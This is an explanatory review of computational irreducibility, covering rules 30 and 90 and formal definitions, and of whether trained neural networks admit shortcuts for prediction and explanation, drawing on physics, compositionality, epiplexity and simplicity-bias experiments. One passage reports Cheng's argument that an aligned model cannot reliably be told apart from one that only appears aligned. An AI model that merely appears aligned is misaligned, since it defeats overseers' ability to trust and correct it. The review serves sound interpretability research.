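# The case that learned and engineered systems are mostly computationally reducible

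## What computational irreducibility is, and the reply to it

A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its later states with substantially less work than running the process. The physicist Stephen Wolfram began writing about the idea in the early 1980s. If such a method, or shortcut, exists, the process is computationally reducible. The orbit of an idealized planet is reducible because an astronomer can use a formula to find the planet's position in a thousand years without calculating its positions in between.

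In 2024 Wolfram extended the idea to neural networks, the systems behind current AI. He argued that their abilities come from irreducible computation, so people should not expect to predict their behavior or fully explain how they work. The opposing view is that useful tasks are mostly simple and networks learn simple functions from them, so there should be shortcuts for predicting and explaining most AI systems.

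Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), describes a computationally irreducible system as one where even a forecaster who knows the exact rule and starting state must do about as much computing as the system itself. This differs from chaos, where the forecaster lacks exact information about the starting state, and a tiny measurement error grows until the forecast is worthless.

### Two cellular automata

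The standard examples are cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that update at each step by the same fixed rule, based on their neighbors' states. In the simplest family, each automaton is a single row of black and white cells, and a cell's next color depends on its current color and those of its left and right neighbors. Three cells can form eight color patterns. A rule assigns a next color to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

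Under rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbors was black. Write black as 1 and white as 0, and each new cell is the sum of its two neighbors, reduced to the remainder after division by 2. Pascal's triangle grows in the same way, without the remainder. So if the automaton starts from one black cell, its pattern is Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers black and the even numbers white. Wolfram gives the formula in the notes to his book: at step t, the cell n places from the center has the color

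C(t, (t + n)/2) mod 2

whenever t + n is even, and is white otherwise. Here C(a, b) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For row 6, position 2, the second entry is (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and C(6, 4) = 15. That is odd, so the cell is black. Running the rule gives the same answer: the online encyclopedia MathWorld lists row 6 as the binary number 1000100010001, with black cells two and six places out on each side.

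The binomial coefficient can be enormous, but there is no need to calculate it. It is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of the lower number lines up with a 1 in the binary form of the upper one. For row 6, that means comparing 100 with 110. For a cell in row one million, it means comparing two numbers of about twenty binary digits, whereas running the rule takes on the order of a trillion cell updates. The shortcut reduces the total work rather than spreading the same work over more processors.

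Rule 30 is almost as simple to write down. If p is the left neighbor, q the cell itself and r the right neighbor, the new color is the remainder when p + q + r + qr is divided by 2. Without the qr term, this would be rule 150, which has a shortcut about as good as rule 90's. Nobody knows a comparable formula for rule 30, which grows a single black cell into a pattern that is regular along its left side and looks random over much of the rest.

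In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the center column of the rule 30 pattern. The third is whether finding the nth cell takes an amount of work at least proportional to n. Running the rule takes about n² updates. Wolfram strongly suspected that rule 30 is irreducible but had no proof. Many statistical tests for randomness and an attempt to train a neural network to predict the column had turned up nothing he could use. But he did not doubt that known regularities in the pattern could reduce the work to somewhat below n², and he called the threshold of n "somewhat arbitrary". So even for the main example of irreducibility, what counts as "substantially less work" is partly a matter of choice.

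*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) gives new ways to represent the rule 30 pattern, but they do not answer the prize questions. It also contains a limited negative result about finding a cell's color from the binary digits of the step number. In rule 150, the color of a cell next to the center column depends only on whether the step number, in binary, ends in an even or an odd number of zeros, so a device with a handful of internal states could read the digits and give the color. In rule 30, any such device that generates the whole center column, reading from the last digit to the first, needs at least 8,191 states. The result does not rule out devices that large or larger.

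### A formal definition

"There is no shortcut" is hard to define precisely. Any single case has a trivial shortcut, which is a program that prints the stored answer. A formula of some kind also always exists, as Wolfram concedes in his book, but it only helps if it is simple and easy to evaluate.

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, get around this by requiring one program that works for every n. Loosely, they call an automaton irreducible if every program that always gets the nth row right has to simulate the automaton in some form. More precisely, each such program must produce, in order, data that amount to rows 1 through n − 1 before it reaches the answer. Data "amount to" a row if a fixed translating program can turn them into that row in far less time than the fastest simulation takes per row on average. The fastest simulation here is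 the fastest program that writes out every row in order up to the nth.

From this they prove that no program can beat the simulation by more than a constant factor. Any program that computes the rows of an irreducible automaton passes through the disguised rows, so we can insert the translator after each of them. The combined program writes out every row, so it is a simulation, and the translations add almost nothing to its running time. It can't be faster than the fastest simulation, so the original program can't beat that simulation by more than a constant factor.

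*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) separates the two intuitions that the definition combines. The first is that no method is faster than going through all the steps. The second, which is stricter, is that any method must compute the earlier states. People asking about AI usually care about the first, since a user who could get a model's answer early would not mind how.

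Applying the definition to AI requires caution for two reasons. First, Zwirn and Delahaye list rule 30, the factorials and the nth prime number as candidates for irreducibility, but they do not prove any particular object irreducible and leave the proofs as an open problem. Second, the definition concerns what happens as n grows without limit, whereas a neural network usually gives its output after a fixed number of operations. One can still reasonably ask whether some method predicts a network's outputs, across a wide range of inputs, with much less computation than running it, but this question is an analogue of the formal one.

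### Neural networks and Wolfram's conclusion about them

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple fixed operation, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Running an input through the layers to get an output is called a forward pass. The weights determine which function the network computes. Wolfram's small demonstration network has about 100 adjustable numbers, while large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting its next piece, have billions.

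Gradient descent is the usual way to set the weights. Training starts from random weights and measures the network's error on a set of examples. It then calculates which small change to each weight would lower the error, makes those changes, and repeats the cycle many times. Engineers choose the examples and the measure of error, but not how the finished network gets its answers.

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram argues that complicated behavior is everywhere among possible programs, and that training picks out pieces of it that happen to give the right results rather than building orderly mechanisms. He bases this on experiments with stripped-down networks, whose solutions looked messy even where a tidy one existed. In his view, people have to make a system computationally reducible if they want to know in advance what it will do, but they have to accept that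 its behavior can be irreducible if they want it to make the richest use of computation. In that case they can trace every step of a trained network and confirm that it works, but they cannot expect a "global human-level explanation" of why.

Wolfram allows that the tasks people give to networks could have had reducible solutions that training finds. He thinks otherwise because of what he saw in the small models, where he writes of processes "we can expect to be" irreducible. This is an expectation, and a complicated appearance is weak evidence for it, because a process that looks complicated can still have a shortcut that nobody has noticed. His own prize announcement contains a counterexample. The digits of successive powers of 3, stacked in rows, also look complicated, yet repeated squaring reaches the nth power with roughly log n multiplications, while the obvious method uses n.

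Wolfram also allows what he calls a loophole, which is that any irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", features that someone can work out with limited effort. In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), he says that there are infinitely many of these pockets and that they make science possible. For example, the pressure and temperature of a gas obey simple laws that people can use without tracking individual molecules. For neural networks, he points to the smooth curves of a large network's error over the course of training. He doubts whether the pockets will include anything people want to know. A smooth error curve, for instance, doesn't show what a medical chatbot will tell a particular patient.

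The thesis troubles researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, because they hope to find mechanisms that would let them predict how a model will behave in situations nobody has tested. If Wolfram is right about the interesting cases, the only general method is to run the model, and that reveals its behavior just in the cases someone thought to run.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) takes a more pessimistic position on different grounds. Cheng argues that if a set of human-readable rules described everything a language model does, it would be an expert system, the kind of program that engineers in the 1980s wrote by turning specialists' knowledge into if-then rules. Since expert systems are weaker than language models, Cheng infers that no such set exists and that whatever makes the models better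 must lie in the part that rules cannot capture. The paper concludes that nobody can reliably tell a model that is aligned with human wishes from one that only appears to be. Cheng may be right that complete explanation is out of reach, but the failure of hand-written rules does not show that every readable set of rules must fall short, including rules that a program might one day extract from a trained network.

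### The reply

The case for reducibility joins results from physics, learning theory and engineering into one argument:

1. The functions that are useful in the world are simple: a short description specifies them, or comes close.
2. Neural networks, and the training that sets their weights, favor simple functions over complex ones.
3. Engineers can compress trained networks a good deal with little loss of performance, as one would expect if the learned functions are simple.
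4. Therefore people can predict and explain the behavior of trained networks cheaply.

Premises 1 and 2 dispute the idea that training produces typical complicated programs. Most possible programs may well be irreducible, but that would matter little if training nearly always finds reducible ones. Premise 3 checks the other two. If a network needed all of its weights for an irreducible computation, removing a large share of them should make it fail.

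The usual theoretical measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string that repeats "01" a thousand times has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A typical string of coin flips has a complexity close to its own length because the program has to contain the string. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a complexity more than ten bits below that length. Changing the programming language shifts the measure by at most a fixed amount. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so experimenters use stand-ins such as the size of a compressed file.

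Premises 1 to 3 are about the length of a description, but the conclusion is about the work of prediction, so it doesn't follow from them. Eight bits specify Rule 30, and a few more lines of program specify the single black starting cell and the loop, but nobody has a fast method for predicting the resulting pattern, which can be any size. Conversely, a table of a million random answers has no short description, but anyone can find a given entry in one lookup.

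The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a separate measure of computation time, logical depth, which is roughly how long an object's shortest program takes to produce it. Zwirn and Delahaye considered defining irreducibility through Kolmogorov complexity or logical depth. They rejected both because a function whose only values are 0 and 1 has no complex or deep values, but computing them for larger and larger n might still require going through all the earlier ones.

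So the reply also needs a reason to think that the simple functions networks learn are quick to predict. It isn't enough that a forward pass is a fairly short computation, because a forward pass is how the network is run, and a shortcut has to take less computation than that.

### Four meanings of "reducible"

People who call a system reducible may mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not support another at all.

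People who call a system reducible may mean that it has a short description. Experiments that shrink networks are directly relevant to this claim. Rule 30 has a very short description, so by this standard it is about as reducible as a system can be.

People who call a system computationally reducible may mean that a fast, exact prediction of its behavior exists, which is the kind of prediction Wolfram's definition concerns. The binomial formula provides one for rule 90, but nobody has one for rule 30. For a neural network, such a prediction would mean getting the same output as the forward pass with much less computation.

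A weaker demand is to predict averages or coarse features quickly, which is possible even for rule 30. Of the first billion cells in its center column, 500,025,038 are black, so "about half" is an accurate forecast for any long stretch within that range and requires no computation. (Whether the proportion converges to exactly one half is another of the prize questions.) Such forecasts can be useful, for instance to a company that wants to know how often its model will make mistakes next month, but they do not identify which answers will be wrong.

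Last, "reducible" may mean that there is an account a person can follow, which speed and correctness do not guarantee. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeta function that had been open since the nineteenth century. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean and has passed several independent checks. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A machine has checked every step, but there is still no explanation that a mathematician could feasibly read.

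Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarizes an excerpt from a book by the reporter Grace Huckins. In the excerpt, the physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce solutions that physicists cannot understand, perhaps quite soon, and calls this prospect the "dystopia of future science". He thinks new tools, possibly AI themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. The excerpt also describes a test by Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in which chess grandmasters studied ideas from the chess program AlphaZero by solving board puzzles, with no verbal explanation. Their puzzle scores improved, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the reasons behind the program's moves, though it was hard to judge how much they understood.

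## The argument from physics that real data need few parameters

The reply to Wolfram starts from the claim that useful functions are simple, and a well-known argument for that claim comes from physics. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, start with a network that has to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white pictures of a million pixels, each with one of 256 grey levels. There are 256^1,000,000 possible pictures. An arbitrary rule would give each picture its own probability of showing a cat, and a list of those probabilities would have far more entries than there are atoms in the universe (about 10⁷⁸). Yet networks with a few million parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers) do the task well.

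The same problem arises with inputs far smaller than a photograph. For n yes-or-no inputs there are 2^(2^n) different yes-or-no functions, so picking out a typical one takes about 2^n bits, which exceeds the number of atoms in the universe once n passes 260. Older theorems guarantee that a large enough network can approximate any smooth function, but that network may have to be larger than anyone could build. The functions that networks learn must therefore belong to a tiny minority of these. Lin and colleagues argue that the laws of physics place the data people care about in much the same minority.

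### From probabilities to energies

It is usually easier to describe how an animal produces a picture than how to identify the animal from the picture. So Lin and colleagues start with the probability that a cat would produce a given picture, and take its negative natural logarithm. They call the result the Hamiltonian, after the function that gives a physical system's energy, because at a fixed temperature the probability of a state falls exponentially as its energy rises. A picture with a probability of one in a thousand has an "energy" of about 6.9, and one with a probability of one in a million has about 13.8.

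Write H_cat and H_dog for the two energies of a picture. Let m_cat be the negative logarithm of the share of cats among all the pictures, and m_dog the same for dogs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, then gives

P(cat, given the picture) = e^(−H_cat − m_cat) / (e^(−H_cat − m_cat) + e^(−H_dog − m_dog))

This operation, called softmax, exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Many classification networks already use it as their last layer. If cats and dogs are equally common and the energies are 100 for cat and 102 for dog, the picture shows a cat with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. A network that can compute the Hamiltonian for each class therefore needs only a softmax layer to become a classifier, and the puzzle reduces to how complicated Hamiltonians are.

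### Counting the parameters

Hamiltonians in physics tend to be polynomials of low degree, typically between 2 and 4. The Hamiltonian of the standard model of particle physics has degree 4. One reason is that a low-degree polynomial approximates any smooth function well for small disturbances. Another is that, by the central limit theorem, the sum of many small independent influences tends toward a bell curve, which has a quadratic Hamiltonian.

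Lin and colleagues illustrate the reduction in parameters with a microphone that records air pressure at n successive moments. For n = 1,000, a general quadratic Hamiltonian has one constant, 1,000 linear terms, 1,000 squares and 499,500 products of two different readings, for a total of 501,501 parameters. If only neighboring readings interact directly (locality), just 999 of the products remain. Measuring each reading from its average also removes the linear terms, which leaves 2,000 parameters. If the same law also holds at every moment (translation symmetry), all the squares share one coefficient and all the neighbor products share another. Together with the constant, that makes three parameters, and a recording of a million readings would also need only three.

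The example shows how quickly the assumptions reduce the number of parameters, but it is much simpler than real sound. A three-parameter model of this type describes a featureless hiss. Speech has structure over much longer stretches of time, so a model of it needs more terms.

### Multiplying with four neurons

A short polynomial is only useful here if a small network can compute it. Every neuron already adds its inputs, and for multiplication Lin and colleagues use a gate of four neurons.

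Let σ be the fixed operation that each neuron applies to its total. If it is smooth and curved at zero, then for small z it is close to σ₀ + σ₁z + σ₂z²/2, where σ₂ is not zero. (If it is curved somewhere else, a constant added to each neuron's total moves the working point there.) To multiply u by v, feed the four neurons the totals u + v, −u − v, u − v and −u + v. Add the first two outputs and subtract the other two. The constants cancel, and so do the linear terms. What remains is

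σ₂(u + v)² − σ₂(u − v)² = 4σ₂uv

so dividing by 4σ₂ gives the product. The approximation is good only for small numbers, but the network can shrink its inputs and enlarge the result to match. Take the exponential function as σ, for instance, and multiply 3 by 5. Dividing both by 100 first and multiplying the result by 10,000 gives 15.0085, and dividing by 1,000 instead gives 15.000085.

A network of fixed size can therefore approximate any fixed polynomial as closely as we like. It needs slightly more than four neurons per multiplication, and greater accuracy requires only more extreme weights. This is stronger than the older theorems, which allow the network to grow without limit as the permitted error shrinks. However, it only shows that a suitable network exists. Gradient descent may not find it, and Lin and colleagues warn that a trained network's weights may not reveal a simple polynomial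 even when the data come from one. The result may therefore be of little help to anyone who hopes to read a network's mechanism off its weights.

### Hierarchies and the need for depth

Lin and colleagues suggest that most real pictures come from a chain of simple steps rather than a single simple formula. Their main example is a satellite's map of the early universe. About ten numbers, such as the density of dark matter, determine roughly 10⁴ numbers that describe how matter clumped together. These determine a map of the background radiation with about 10⁸ numbers. Adding radio noise from our galaxy to this map produces sky maps with 10⁹ numbers, and the telescope records about 10¹². The data grow a hundred-billion-fold, but each step has a manageable description, so the whole chain does too.

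The network's task is to work backwards through the chain, from the recording to the causes. Lin and colleagues prove that it can do this one step at a time, keeping only the information that bears on the levels above, without losing any information about the causes. A stack of small networks can therefore reverse the whole chain if a small network can reverse each step.

They also prove that flattening such a stack into a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can greatly increase the number of neurons needed. To multiply n numbers to arbitrary accuracy, a network with smooth neurons and one hidden layer needs 2^n neurons, or 4,294,967,296 for 32 numbers. A deep network can multiply the numbers in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. For 32 numbers, this takes five rounds, 31 gates and 124 neurons. The difference depends on the type of input, though. If the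 inputs are all 0 or 1, their product is 1 only when their sum is n, which one neuron can check.

This result, however, counts against shortcuts. Replacing five rounds with one would save sequential steps, but the total work would grow exponentially, so in such a case a flat network is not an efficient substitute for a deep one.

### Few parameters, much computation

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this simplicity can be lost. If data come from a very simple Hamiltonian but some of the variables are hidden, the distribution of the others will generally be quite complicated. If we observe only scrambled functions of the variables, the result "will generally be a mess". A photograph has both problems to some degree, because it hides whatever is behind the nearest object and merges a surface's lighting and color into one brightness value. So locality in the physical world doesn't guarantee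 locality in the pixels, and researchers have to check for it case by case.

Cryptography provides a more extreme case. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a short secret key into a long string. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that no program that runs in a reasonable time can distinguish a good generator's output from coin flips. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist but have not proved it. The output can be described in a few lines, but a network trained on it would learn nothing.

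Having few parameters also doesn't mean that using them takes little computation. Lin and colleagues point out that the 32 parameters of the standard model define the entire probability distribution of megapixel galaxy pictures, since they specify how primordial hydrogen turned into galaxies. But to get the probability of one particular picture from those parameters, someone would have to calculate how the hydrogen evolved. Running the process backwards can be harder still. In the satellite example, cosmologists have found practical methods for each step, with computation that grows between the first and the third power of the number of inputs. The argument doesn't guarantee that such methods exist for other processes, and nobody can feasibly reverse a good pseudorandom generator.

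Rule 30's update formula is a polynomial of degree two, involves only neighboring cells and is the same everywhere in the row. These are the three properties that let the microphone data be described with few parameters, yet there is no known shortcut for predicting Rule 30's later states. If every law of nature were like Rule 30, Lin and colleagues could be right that real data need few parameters, and Wolfram could still be right that prediction requires simulating each step.

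The physics better supports predictions of coarse features. Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description with a cruder one that keeps only some features. In a toy model of images, Lin and colleagues give the Hamiltonian one term for brightness, one for how quickly brightness changes from place to place, and further terms for finer and finer detail. They replace each block of pixels with a single pixel based on its average. If the blocks are two pixels wide, each round leaves the second term's coefficient unchanged, divides the third's by 4 and divides the fourth's by 16. After five rounds, the third coefficient is about a thousand times smaller. A network that only has to judge large-scale features can ignore nearly all the terms, which reduces its total work.

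However, someone has to choose the features first. Lin and colleagues give the example of Alice, who wants to know whether a liquid will burn her finger. She can ignore the positions of about 10²³ particles because the temperature is nearly all she needs to know, but it might be useless for a different question. They insist that no coarse-graining is natural until someone specifies what it should predict. This does not answer Wolfram's doubt about pockets of reducibility, because the question someone cares about may have no summary like temperature.

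### Simple rules can require large models

Finzi and colleagues raise a further difficulty, which is that a network may need a long description even if it learns from the output of a process with a short one. Their example is the game-playing program AlphaZero, which learned without human games, from the rules of the game and a training procedure, both short. Yet the trained networks are large. By the usual measures, including Kolmogorov complexity, they contain almost no information beyond the rules, because a short program could regenerate them by repeating the training.

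Finzi and colleagues resolve this by limiting the observer's computing time. Among models that run within the limit, they pick the one that minimizes the combined length of the model and the data encoded with it. They call the length of that model the data's epiplexity and count the rest of the description as randomness for that observer. An observer with unlimited time could store only the rules and simulate them, but one with limited time has to learn the regularities that the rules produce, and there may be many of those.

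They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid. Its rule fits in a sentence, but its patterns include many kinds of objects that move and collide in regular ways. One of these, the glider, shifts by one cell diagonally every four steps. Anyone who knows this can predict, without updating any cells, where an undisturbed glider will be after four million steps. Adding knowledge of gliders to a model makes the model longer but its predictions faster. So a large network is no evidence against reducibility in Wolfram's sense, because some of its parameters may encode shortcuts like this one. Likewise, the small number of parameters in physics is no reason to expect small networks.

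### Does physics explain it?

Researchers also dispute whether physics is the right explanation. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017), in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, agree that deep networks succeed because the functions they learn have a special structure. They study compositional functions, which are built out of other functions, and in particular those where each part takes only a few inputs. With eight inputs, for example, four parts could each combine a different pair of inputs, two more could combine those results, and a final part could give the answer.

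For functions with limited roughness, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of (1/ε)^n neurons to get within an error of ε, where n is the number of inputs. This exponential growth with n is known as the curse of dimensionality. A deep network whose layout matches a two-input hierarchy needs only about (n − 1)(1/ε)² neurons. For eight inputs and an error of 0.1, ignoring constant factors, that means 700 neurons instead of 100 million.

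Poggio and colleagues also tested whether locality or translation symmetry contributes more to the performance of image networks. Convolutional networks have both, because they process small patches of a picture and normally apply the same weights to every patch. The team trained one network with shared weights and another that could use different weights in each place on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Both clearly outperformed networks without local structure, and Poggio and colleagues conclude that locality is the main advantage. In the microphone example, by contrast, locality and symmetry both removed most of the remaining parameters.

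They doubt that physics accounts for any of this, for three reasons. First, only a function of an image, not the image itself, can be compositional in their sense, and whether it is depends on what someone wants to know about the image. Second, their theorems require a local structure that the chain of causes described by Lin and Tegmark lacks, so the theorems cannot support it. Third, the Game of Life has a local rule, yet a large enough grid can carry out any computation. Local laws are therefore compatible with any behavior, although the simulation may be very inefficient.

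Poggio and colleagues conjecture instead that the explanation lies in the brain. A neuron cannot connect to every point in the visual field, so brains have to use local, layered methods, which then shape language and the problems people find interesting. On this view, networks do well at human tasks because people pick tasks that suit such methods. They don't claim to have shown this, and they describe the arguments on both sides as not yet rigorous.

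Eight years later, Poggio co-wrote an explanation that doesn't rely on physics or the brain. In *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) prove that every efficiently computable function is compositional in the relevant sense. A function is efficiently computable if the number of steps needed to compute it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Any such computation can be unrolled into a circuit with a manageable number of gates, each with only a few inputs, and these gates are the parts that make up the function. A deep network of reasonable size can therefore represent any function that a computer can compute in reasonable time.

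This is a good answer to the puzzle of the million pixels, but it applies too broadly to support the case for reducibility. Running rule 30 for n steps on a row of n cells takes about n² updates with three inputs each, so it is also a compositional function. The property separates functions that are feasible to compute from those that are not, so every irreducible process that a computer can run in reasonable time has it too.

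Danhofer and colleagues also stress that a network may be able to represent a function but not learn it. A 1986 theorem of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali implies that no efficient method can learn every function of this kind from examples, provided that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Some subclasses are learnable, such as "staircase" functions, in which each complicated term extends a simpler one by a variable, so training can proceed from one to the next. Training data may also show the intermediate steps, as a worked solution in a textbook does. Perhaps most real tasks have such helpful structure, but that is an empirical claim that the theorem does not establish.

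*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) looks for this structure in the data. Favero shows that convolutional networks, in the idealized limit of infinitely wide layers, escape the curse of dimensionality when the target function is local. Favero also models data with a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that repeatedly expand a symbol into smaller ones, as a sentence expands into phrases and then words. The number of examples needed to learn such a grammar grows only as a power of the data's dimension. The theory also predicts that a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise in small steps, will go through a phase transition, or sudden change of behavior, when it generates data of this kind. Favero found this transition in experiments with images and text.

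This is better evidence than an appeal to the laws of nature, because the prediction could have failed. It is still indirect, since other kinds of structure might produce a similar transition. It also concerns how data are structured, and therefore how many examples a network needs, rather than whether anyone can predict the trained network with less work than running it.

### Text and human choices

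Language models learn from text, which is several steps removed from particle physics. Lin and colleagues address this with a thought experiment in which a random sample of artists are asked to draw a cute kitten. The drawings would vary in complicated ways, but the instruction is short, each artist makes a series of fairly simple choices, and even the information about cats stored in the artists' brains is modest in size. Lin and colleagues expect human-made drawings, text and music to be more complex than simple physical systems, but much closer to natural data than to random functions.

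The comparison with random functions is surely right, but it is a weak test, because a novel can be nothing like random noise and still depend on many particulars. Locality is also weaker in text, where a name on the first page may settle the meaning of a sentence three hundred pages later. Favero's results suggest that text still has a layered structure. But no grammar captures the facts in text, such as birthdays, place names and the outcomes of old lawsuits. No known law lets us derive these from a few parameters, so a model has to store them to get them right.

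*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the ideas of Finzi and colleagues to markets, another case of human choices. The mechanism behind prices may be partly deterministic, but an investor with limited computing power still has to discover it from the prices. Someone who already had a market simulator's code might have almost nothing left to learn from its output, but in markets and elsewhere, a short mechanism is of little use to people who haven't found it.

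### What a simple environment would allow

A theorem from May 2026 connects the simplicity of the world to the possibility of explaining an AI. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the AI's output probabilities to any precision. They then prove, up to a constant and a small logarithmic term, that

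(average surprise at the right answer) + (average length of the explanation) ≥ (average complexity of the right answer, given the question)

The first term measures the AI's performance as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, so a good AI has a low value. The term on the right is the Kolmogorov complexity of the answer given the question.

In the proof, a program uses the explanation to compute the AI's probabilities. A standard coding method can then identify the right answer with a number of bits about equal to the AI's surprisal. The explanation and this code together form a program that turns the question into the answer, so their combined length must be at least that of the shortest such program. In a complex environment, where that shortest program is long, an AI that performs well cannot have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful.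 Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should expect explanations of AI to remain incomplete.

In a simple environment the obstacle disappears. If the right answer is always a copy of the question, a perfect AI has a one-line explanation. The case that Lin and colleagues describe, a short law plus random noise, poses almost as little difficulty. The noise makes each answer complex, but the AI cannot predict it, so the surprise term grows along with the complexity and the explanation can stay short. Suzuki and Wang similarly show that randomness alone puts no lower limit on the explanation's length. The limit matters when answers are complicated and a good AI still gets them right, as with the stored facts in text.

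So, by the theorem, the dispute about explanation depends partly on how simple an AI's environment is. If the environment is simple enough, a short and faithful explanation of some good AI is possible. Gradient descent may not produce an AI with such an explanation, because a network can do a simple task in a needlessly complicated way. Suzuki and Wang doubt that environments such as human language are simple. They argue that text generation performed poorly until large language models arrived, which suggests that no short program does it well. This is reasonable evidence, though a short program could exist that nobody has found, and they concede that no computation can settle the matter.

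The bound is also weak for a single question, because an answer's complexity cannot be much more than its length. For a cat-or-dog classifier, the theorem therefore places almost no constraint on an explanation. The constraint is significant only if we treat a large batch of questions and answers as one, so that the explanation must cover everything the AI knows about the whole batch.

Suzuki and Wang use length because people can only read so much. A person reading day and night at an ordinary speed takes in about 4 billion bits of text a year. A model with 7 billion parameters at 8 bits each has 56 billion bits, so its weights are a completely faithful explanation that would take about fourteen years to read. But shortness is necessary for understanding, not sufficient, and the theorem doesn't account for running time, which Suzuki and Wang list as a limitation. By their definition, a compact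 simulator of hydrogen collapsing into galaxies would completely explain an AI that assigned the correct probabilities to galaxy pictures, even if the simulator needed longer than the age of the universe to evaluate one picture.

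## Sampling experiments on random networks

Even if most useful functions are simple, a network trained on examples of one might learn a different function. Many functions fit the training examples but differ on other inputs, and most of them are complicated. The reply to Wolfram therefore depends on its second premise, that networks favor simple functions. Researchers have tested part of this premise without training, by setting a network's weights at random and checking which function it computes.

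These experiments study the parameter-function map, which takes a network's weights to the input-output function it computes. Many settings of the weights produce the same function. If every function had an equal share of the settings, a random draw of the weights would almost always give a complicated function, because almost all functions are complicated. A random draw will usually give a simple function only if simple functions have far larger shares than complicated ones.

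### Seven yes-or-no inputs

A network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, can receive 2⁷ = 128 input patterns, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible yes-or-no functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The probability of picking any particular function in a uniform draw is about 3 in 10³⁹. In ten billion uniform draws, the chance of drawing the same function twice would be less than one in a billion billion.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons each and one output. Its neurons used ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. The researchers checked that the network can express almost all of the 2^128 Boolean functions of seven inputs, then drew random weights for it up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

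Some functions appeared repeatedly. When the team ranked the functions by frequency, the probability of the function at rank r was close to 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. By this formula, the most common function accounts for about 1% of all draws, more than 10³⁶ times its share under a uniform draw. If the formula holds for the whole ranking, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, though no feasible sample could confirm that it does.

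Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 bits, its outputs for the 128 patterns in numerical order. They then scored the string's complexity with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which is related to the method behind zip files. The algorithm splits a string into "words" wherever a new sequence appears, so a repetitive string needs few words and gets a low score. In 100 million draws, all the high-probability functions had low scores. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results, and changing the distribution of the weights made little difference.

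The team also studied a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. There are far too many possible labelings to estimate their probabilities by counting repeats, so the team estimated them from a theory of very wide networks. Again, the more probable labelings were simpler, this time measured by how often a small change to a picture alters its label.

### The simplicity-bias bound

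These results fit a general bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived for a wide range of systems, including the folding of RNA molecules and a model of financial trading. For a neural network it is

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights give the function f, and K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f. The constants a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on f, and a is positive. Dingle and colleagues estimate a by dividing the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible functions by the highest complexity among them, and set b to zero by default.

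For the seven-input network, suppose we scale the complexity measure so that the most complex functions score 128. Then a = 128/128 = 1. A function with complexity 20 has a probability of at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, so it could appear roughly a hundred times in 100 million draws. For a function with complexity 120, the limit is 2⁻¹²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁶, so we shouldn't expect to see it.

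The proof describes functions using a program that goes through every setting of the weights, lists the resulting functions with their probabilities, and assigns each function a code word, with shorter words for more probable functions. A function with a probability of one in a thousand gets a word of about 11 bits. The program and the code word together specify the function, so its complexity is at most about 11 bits plus the length of the program. If the network's layout is easy to describe, the program is short, so every probable function must be simple. The program is impractical for prediction, however, because it runs every possible network to describe one function.

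The formula gives only an upper bound, so a simple function can still be improbable. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) describes two RNA shapes with the same complexity score, one of which is about 560 times more probable than the other. The rarer shape has several isolated bonds, which RNA does not easily form. Similarly, a perceptron, a network with a single neuron, cannot compute "exactly one of these two inputs is 1" with any weights, so this very simple function has a probability of zero.

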